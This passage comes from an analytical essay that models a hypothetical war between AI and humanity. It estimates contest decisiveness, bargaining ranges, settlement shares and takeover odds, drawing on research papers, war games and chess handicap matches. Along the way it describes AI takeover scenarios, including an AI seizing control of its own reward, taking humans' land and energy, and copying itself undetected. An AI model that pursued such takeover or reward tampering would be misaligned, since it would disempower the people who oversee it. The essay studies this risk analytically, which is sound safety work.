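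Attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how much later the second AI starts to develop. Chance plays no part once the three durations are set, so decisiveness is infinite, but uncertainty about the durations still gives a probability of success. In one example, if we measure time in days, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The attack is usually about 12 days too slow and has only a 0.3% chance of success. Tripling the standard deviations would raise the chance to 18%.

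In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, which leaves out chance, it makes no difference whether AI capabilities grow steadily or start slowly and then speed up. Nick Bostrom had argued that the second pattern favours the leader, because a six-month lead becomes a much larger gap in capability once growth speeds up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their conclusion would no longer hold if the chance of victory depended on relative capability. They suggest extending the model with the ratio and difference forms, but don't propose values for m or k.

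They also think their model is a poor fit for a conflict between AI and humans. Humans have no equivalent of the lag, and an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would probably have to fight something closer to a conventional war.

### What each side would accept instead of war

Models of conflict between AI and humans often take the chance of victory, or the gain from fighting, as given. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) summarises the AI's incentive as a single number, its gain from fighting. If that number is zero or more, the only equilibrium is for the AI to fight and humans to try to strike first. To apply this to a real system, we would need to know the number, which would depend partly on how decisive the conflict was.

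Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things that both sides want, so if the two sides agree about their chances of winning and can trust each other's promises, there is always some division of resources that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of victory, the winner takes everything, and war would destroy 20% of all resources. Fighting is worth 90% of the remaining 80% to the AI, which is 72% of the original total. It is worth 8% to humans. Both sides therefore do better with any settlement that gives the AI between 72% and 92% and leaves humans the rest. If p is the AI's chance of victory and d is the proportion that war would destroy, the AI's share lies between:

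p × (1 − d)  and  1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)

(The paper accidentally omits the first "1 −" from the upper limit.) The range is always as wide as d, while p determines where it lies. Goldstein doesn't say how capability determines p, but we can use the ratio form. Here is what humans could get from an AI with ten times their input if war would destroy 20%:

| Decisiveness m | AI's chance of victory | Humans' share in a settlement |
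|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 19% to 39% |
| 1 | 91% | 7% to 27% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.8% to 21% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.008% to 20% |

War can follow if the sides disagree about their chances of winning. If the AI believes it has a 90% chance and humans believe the AI has only a 60% chance, the AI demands at least 72% and humans demand at least 32%. These demands total 104%, so no division can satisfy both sides.

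The sides could agree that the AI has a tenfold advantage and still fight because they disagree about the decisiveness parameter, m. Suppose war would destroy only 10% of what is at stake. An AI that believed m was 2 would demand at least 89% of the total, and humans who believed it was 0.5 would demand at least 22%. Those demands add up to more than 100%, so no peaceful split would satisfy both sides.

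Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, and there is no record of earlier wars between AI and humans. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI could beat them.

Even if the sides agree about the odds, they may not be able to trust each other's promises. Suppose an AI and humanity are evenly matched this year, but the AI will have a 90% chance of victory from next year on. They are dividing ten years of resources, and war would destroy 20% of whatever remained. If humans fight now, they can expect four years' worth of resources. If they wait, they can get at most all of this year's resources and 28% of the next nine years', or about 3.5 years' worth. An equal split for all ten years would be better for both sides than war, but next year the AI could demand more.

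Lower decisiveness makes this problem less severe. If the AI's growing advantage raised its chance of victory only to 76%, humans could get as much as 4.5 years' worth by waiting. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow, which would reduce both kinds of risk.

### Peace on worse terms

A settlement can be better than war for humans and still leave them worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that this becomes more likely as AI grows more capable. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, humans need 25% of all resources to live as well as they did before. The settlements in the 90% example give humans between 8% and 28%, so most of them fall short.

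Mohseni's model has no contest success function or decisiveness parameter. (It does have a p, but this stands for the AI's bargaining power, not its chance of victory.) What matters is how much leverage humans have. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them as well off as before only if the share they need is smaller than the sum of two fractions of its potential output:

- the fraction that depends on human work and institutions
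- the fraction that humans could make it lose if bargaining failed

If the AI depends on humans for 30% of its output, it may be willing to give them the 25% they need. If it depends on them for only 10%, humans must also be able to make it lose more than 15% of its output. Mohseni assumes that both fractions shrink as AI improves, partly because the same amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more. High decisiveness could further reduce the fraction humans can make it lose, if it allowed the AI to win quickly and with few losses.

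Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would gain from continued trade. Mohseni replies that the AI gains nothing from trade once it no longer needs what humans supply. Matthew Barnett argues that such an AI would also have less reason to harm humans. Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave humans alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. But an AI with insatiable goals would always have a use for humans' land and energy.

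A supporter of the bargaining approach could answer Mohseni that even a bad settlement is better than war, and that humans could negotiate better terms before they lost their leverage. Mohseni also recommends that humans build ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. But people would later have to enforce those terms against an AI that might be able to outwit them.

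### Winning whenever winning is possible

Some arguments don't estimate the odds. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that an advanced AI may try to take control of whatever provides its reward. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, they assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat an imperfect opponent in any game it is possible to win.

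This assumes very high decisiveness, except in games where nobody can force a win, such as tic-tac-toe. The meaning of "possible" is less clear when luck is involved. Someone with one of a hundred raffle tickets can possibly win, but being more intelligent won't make it likely. The assumption is therefore plausible only if some strategy would win reliably with the resources the AI has. People disagree about whether such a strategy exists against humanity.

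Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that superhuman AI cannot exist under certain conditions. An AI counts as superhuman only if no human ever outperforms it in any game. The proof also assumes that a rational human can read the AI's strategy, while the AI can't predict the human's.

Ismail uses a game in which two players take turns to continue or stop. The pot grows each time somebody continues, and the player who stops gets the larger part. A human who knows when the AI plans to stop can stop just before it. An AI that stopped immediately would avoid this, but it would do worse than ordinary people, so Ismail wouldn't call it superhuman either. Ismail accepts that superhuman AI may be possible if humans can't read its strategy. The argument has little bearing on war, because an AI could lose this game and still defeat humanity.

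The bargaining theory faces a strong objection from people who expect an AI to win whenever it can. They argue that a powerful enough AI wouldn't need to settle. Goldstein largely concedes this. He considers only AI with roughly human-level power, and says models like his don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of resources, a settlement would give humans between 0.1% and 1.1% of the resources.

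According to the bargaining theory, an AI that is certain to win a war may still do better by avoiding it, because war can destroy some of what the AI wants. If war would destroy 20% of it, the AI would do better to leave humans anything up to 20% than to fight. But humans could not insist on that much, because even the smallest offer would be better for them than a war they were sure to lose.

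## Could decisiveness be estimated for AI against humans?

Suppose an AI beats humans 99% of the time in some kind of contest. In the ratio form, the AI could be 99 times as capable as its opponents with m at 1, about 10 times with m at 2, or 9,801 times with m at 0.5. Logarithms make the difficulty plain:

ln(odds) = m × ln(capability ratio)

The results give us only the product on the right, so doubling m looks the same as squaring the ratio. With more contests, we could estimate the 99% more precisely, but we still couldn't separate the two factors. Statisticians call this an identification problem. To solve it, we need to measure the inputs without looking at who won.

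### No agreed unit of intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed unit that would let us compare AI with humans the way historians compare armies by counting soldiers. Elo ratings can't serve as one because they are calculated from the results we are trying to explain. They also depend on which other players are being rated. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls comparisons of Elo scores between papers unreliable for this reason.

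Jerdee and Newman faced the same problem when they compared different kinds of competition. They measured the skill gap between a typical pair of competitors in levels, where a competitor beats someone one level below 73% of the time. The gap was about 1.2 levels in online chess, 1.7 in international football and 101 among captive hyenas. These figures depend on who is competing as well as on the game. As they point out, a chess tournament for world-class players would have few levels, even though people play chess at many. The lower figure for chess therefore doesn't mean that it takes less skill than football, and we can't apply any of these figures to a contest between humans and AI.

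Separate tests of ability would avoid the circularity, but they can give different capability ratios. Fogelson and colleagues discuss two common measures, the success rate on a fixed task and the length of task that an AI can complete. Suppose one AI makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task and a newer one in 0.1%. The longest task that each completes at least half the time grows from about 69 steps to 693, a ratio of 10. On ten-step tasks, the success rate rises only from 90% to 99%, a ratio of 1.1. If the new AI beats the old one at odds of 10 to 1, m is about 1 when capability is measured by task length and about 25 when it is measured by success rate.

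Material resources can also be hard to reduce to a single ratio. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models play both sides of a nuclear crisis in which one state has 16 army divisions and the other has 140, a ratio of nearly 9. Each side also has a rating for conventional fighting power. In a sample display the ratings are 0.57 and 0.88, a ratio of about 1.5. An estimate of m based on the ratings would be five times as high as one based on the divisions. The state with fewer divisions also has more nuclear warheads, so it isn't obvious which side is stronger.

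### Varying resources until the odds are even

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that plays Generals.io, an online strategy game. The program won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the game's community considers the best ever, which is odds of 2.8 to 1. Stockfish's expected odds against the best human are at least 60 to 1. The program might have a smaller lead in skill than Stockfish, or Generals.io might be less decisive than chess.

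Handicaps could help to tell these apart. Suppose an AI wins 91% of its games when both sides have equal resources. Two explanations fit this equally well, but they predict different results once we take resources away from the AI:

| AI's resources compared with humans' | m = 1, AI 10 times as effective | m = 2, AI 3.2 times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 91% | 91% |
| About a third | 76% | 50% |
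| A tenth | 50% | 9% |

At even odds, m drops out of the formula, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The handicap that makes the odds even therefore gives the AI's effectiveness multiplier, and the rate at which the odds change around that point gives m. We don't need a unit of intelligence, because we measure intelligence by the resources it can replace. If intelligence is instead one ingredient of capacity, we would also need a separate measure of it to find m.

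Leela Chess Zero's tournament in Jerusalem used a crude version of this design. Players who won their first game with an extra rook got only one extra knight in the second round, while one of the losers got two. Such experiments are easy to run in chess. The project's handicap programs, which run on one volunteer's home computers, have played more than a million games.

The handicap that makes a game even depends on the opponents, though. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2321 against the whole field and 2417 against the titled players. The organisers attribute this to the program playing as if its opponents were strong and often allowing early draws, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

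How far skill can make up for weaker forces also depends on the game. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which one side had two infantry units and the other had one. During training, the program with one unit never won more than 35% of its games, even though its opponent moved at random. Skill couldn't make up for having half as many units, although it had made up for a missing rook in chess. We would therefore have to run handicap experiments in a setting close to the conflict we care about.

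### Changing the computing power or the luck

Another design gives the same AI different amounts of computing power, which we can measure exactly. In the baseline from *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), an AI uses extra computing power only to make more independent attempts and keeps the best one. It gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power, which corresponds to an m of 1. An AI that gains more is using the extra computing power more effectively than it would by making repeated attempts.

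This requires little besides computing power, because AIs can play each other. But the exponent combines two effects: how much useful thinking the extra computing power produces, and how much that thinking improves the odds. Like the exponents from board games, it also wouldn't measure how an AI compares with a human.

*RuleSmith* (2026), a paper about using AI to balance the rules of games, includes a small test of this kind against people. Three of the researchers won 55 of 60 games against an AI with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and 48 of 60 against one with eight billion. Quadrupling the network's size therefore cut the humans' odds of winning from 11:1 to 4:1, which implies an exponent of about 0.73 for network size. With so few games, though, any exponent from zero to 1.5 is plausible.

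We could also test how m responds to luck by adding luck to a single game, for example by replacing one move in ten with a random one. This would be better than comparing chess with poker, which also require different skills. If the players stay the same, any fall in the favourite's odds comes from the added luck. We would still have to judge how much luck a real conflict contains. The experiment also needs more games as luck increases. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 games.

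### War games with AI

The closest existing scenario is an exercise from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, in which 10 to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council. They learn of a huge cyberattack and, about a week later in the game, find out that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. Many participants thought current capabilities would be inadequate. But the exercise ends with advice to the president and has no winner, so we can't use it to estimate how often humans would survive such an attack.

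Some games put people against an AI. In one, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), fifteen NATO military representatives faced a Russia run by ChatGPT. The game lasted five turns, and experts judged how realistically the AI behaved, not whether it won. They found it more measured than real Russian leaders, partly because its instructions penalised escalation. Even if the game had produced a winner, the result would have reflected how an AI performs when told to be cautious.

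A person can also play the AI, but then the game leaves out the advantage we want to measure. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking this role and admits that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans.

Repeating these games takes many hours of players' time. Girven, of RAND, reports that 52 runs of its AI crisis exercises took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 per run. Measuring a win rate to within five percentage points could take nearly 400 runs, or more than 10,000 player hours. *RTSGameBench* (2026), which tests AI models in a real-time strategy game, leaves out its human results because ten games per match-up were too few to be informative. If humans win seven games out of ten, a 90% confidence interval for their true win rate runs from 44% to 87%.

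League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that games between AIs can be run hundreds of times in hours, compared with dozens of times over months for games between people. But they warn that repetition doesn't remove a model's own bias. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. In another set of games, two nuclear powers avoided war until League and Dawson gave one of them an explicit goal of winning a border dispute.

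Another problem with using war games to estimate m is that somebody has to decide who wins each clash. If the rules already include a contest success function, the results will mostly reproduce the m that the designers chose. An exercise on a real but isolated computer network would avoid this, because each attack would either work or fail. Researchers could vary the number of defenders, the AI's computing power and the time available, and record who ended up in control. The results would be informative about cyberattacks, but less so about a conflict that also involved factories and armies.

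### A calculation with unequal resources

Suppose an AI has 1,000 times humanity's intelligence but one hundredth of its material resources. If intelligence is an ingredient of capacity with weight b:

AI's capacity / humans' capacity = 1,000^b × (1/100)^(1−b)

The AI has a tenth of humans' capacity when b is 0.2 and 3.2 times their capacity when b is 0.5. The table gives its chance of winning for three values of m, which roughly match the estimate from older European battles, the plain lottery and the estimate from the Second World War.

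| Weight on intelligence, b | m = 0.7 | m = 1 | m = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 9% | 0.04% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 98% |

The AI is the favourite if the weight b is above 0.4 and the underdog if it is below. Higher decisiveness, m, raises the favourite's chance of winning but doesn't change which side is the favourite, so even a perfect estimate of m wouldn't tell us who was more likely to win unless we also knew whether b was above 0.4.

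Suppose we think b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, and m is equally likely to be 0.7, 1 or 3.4. The six combinations give an average chance of 45%, while putting the middle values (b = 0.35 and m = 1) into the formula gives 36%. If m is 3.4, one side is almost certain to win and we just don't know which, so the 45% doesn't mean the fight is evenly balanced.

Whether we average the odds over possible values of m or use a middle value matters more when one side is far ahead. Suppose an AI has 1,000 times humans' overall capacity, and m is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. Humans' chance of winning is then 3.1%, 0.1% or one in a million. The average is about 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% chance at the middle value. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that m is 0.5, so evidence against low values of m would change our estimate far more than evidence about high ones.

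### From one battle to many

If Alan has a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent battles, he has about a 98% chance of winning the majority. His odds rise from 1.5 to 1 in a battle to about 49 to 1 in the war. For closely matched sides, deciding a war by the majority of n independent battles multiplies m by about 0.8 × √n, which is about 8 when n is 101.

This effect is weaker when the same luck affects many battles. For example, the weather might favour one side for a whole season, or one side might break the other's codes. In every row of the next table, Alan wins 60% of battles on average, but in the last two rows his chance depends on conditions that stay the same throughout the war.

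| Alan's chance in every battle of the war | Chance of winning most of 101 battles |
|---|---|
| Always 60% | 98% |
| 70% or 50%, equally likely | 75% |
| 80% or 40%, equally likely | 51% |

In the last row, Alan wins nearly every war in which conditions favour him and loses nearly every other one. Fighting more battles can't average out luck that they all share. If r is the correlation between the results of any two battles, n battles average out luck about as well as this number of independent ones:

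n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at only 0.04, 101 battles count as about 20 independent ones, and no number of battles counts as more than 25. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a study of a rule change in professional esports, uses an effective number of rounds for the same reason. It also warns that its results don't identify Tullock's parameter, which is a property of an assumed formula. The study measures how well match results reveal ability, which can change with match length even if m for each round stays the same.

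Battles can also affect each other through the effort each side makes. *Winner's Effort in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (Barbieri and Serena, 2024) studies contests in which a different pair of players fights each battle and the team with the most wins gets the prize. In equilibrium, a team's chance of winning is the same in every battle that still matters, whatever happened earlier. If the same two players fight every battle, though, the one who falls behind has more to do to catch up and may become discouraged, so an early lucky win can decide the whole contest. A war between the same two sides seems closer to the second case, unless a separate group fights each battle and bears its costs.

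An AI takeover might depend on a few events, such as whether people noticed the AI copying itself to another computer, rather than on many battles. There would then be little averaging across events, and the decisiveness m of a single event would matter most.

### Beyond the observed range

The formulas disagree most about very unequal contests. Uncertainty about m also matters more there, even if the ratio form is exactly right. If m is between 0.5 and 0.9, roughly the plausible range for the older European battles, an army outnumbered two to one has a 35% to 41% chance of winning. An army outnumbered 1,000 to 1 has a 0.2% to 3% chance.

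Some of the other formulas are easy to test. If we made both sides larger but kept the ratio at two to one, and the favourite's odds changed, the ratio form would be wrong. Jia and Skaperdas point out that the Second World War data can't be used to fit the difference form because they contain only ratios.

Ruling out a small, permanent chance of an upset is harder. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3 / n. An AI that won 300 contests in a row might still lose 1% of the time. To show a win rate of at least 99.9%, we would need about 3,000 contests without a loss. At 27 player hours each, that would take about 81,000 player hours.

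There is some evidence that upsets can persist even when one side is much stronger. Jerdee and Newman found that among captive mice, the stronger animal's chance of winning levels off clearly below certainty, however large its lead. They could detect this because the typical pair of mice was very unequal. The result is a good reason to include very unequal contests in any experiment, although mice aren't a model for a war with AI.

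### Opponents that learn and inputs that grow

Experiments can also mislead because people improve with practice. In Leela Chess Zero's queen-for-knight challenge, the eventual winner, Jeffery Xiong, lost more games than he won on his first day. He said his many earlier games against a version that gave up its queen for nothing had helped.

Practice also makes it hard to measure the effect of thinking time in that challenge. The program performed more than 100 rating points worse when each player got an extra second per move. But most opponents had already played it at the faster speed, so their improvement may have come partly from experience. Randomly assigning players to the two speeds would separate these effects, though it would require a larger number of strong players.

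*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how people and AI models learn to beat simple computer opponents that don't adapt. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 approached the best possible win rate sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar rate. An experiment that stopped early would therefore show a larger AI advantage than a longer one, though a real conflict might also end before people could catch up.

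The inputs may also change during the conflict. In the simulation that Adler describes, each 30-minute round represents a few months, and the AI becomes more capable every round. If b is 0.2 and m is 1, the AI with 1,000 times humans' intelligence and a hundredth of their resources starts with a 9% chance of winning. If its resources double relative to humans' in each round, it reaches even odds after a little over four doublings and an 83% chance after seven.

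A single estimate of the odds in such a conflict means little unless it specifies when the decisive fight happens. Timing would matter even more in a more decisive contest. Increasing m from 1 to 3.4 would lower the AI's initial chance of winning to 0.04% and raise its chance after seven doublings to 99.5%.

### A contest that happens once

Economists can estimate contest success functions when similar contests happen repeatedly. In *Structural Analysis of Tullock Contests*, Huang and He show how to estimate one even when each side's costs are private, and apply their method to US House elections. Hundreds of House seats are up for election every two years, but a war for control of the world might happen only once.

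A probability can still describe how confident we should be about a single event, but we can't check it by counting results. League and Dawson face a similar problem with nuclear war, for which there is no data. They suggest comparing an AI's choices with mathematically optimal play, historical decisions and what people do in the same games. For conflict with AI, we could also ask researchers to predict the results of smaller contests, such as an AI's attempts to get past a security team, and see whether their estimates of m remain accurate when the resources change.

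We would learn little about m from the final contest if the AI won. If one theory gave the AI a 91% chance of winning and another gave it 99.9%, an AI victory would favour the second theory by only 1.1 to 1. If humans won, they would still be around to use the result, which would favour the first theory by about 90 to 1.
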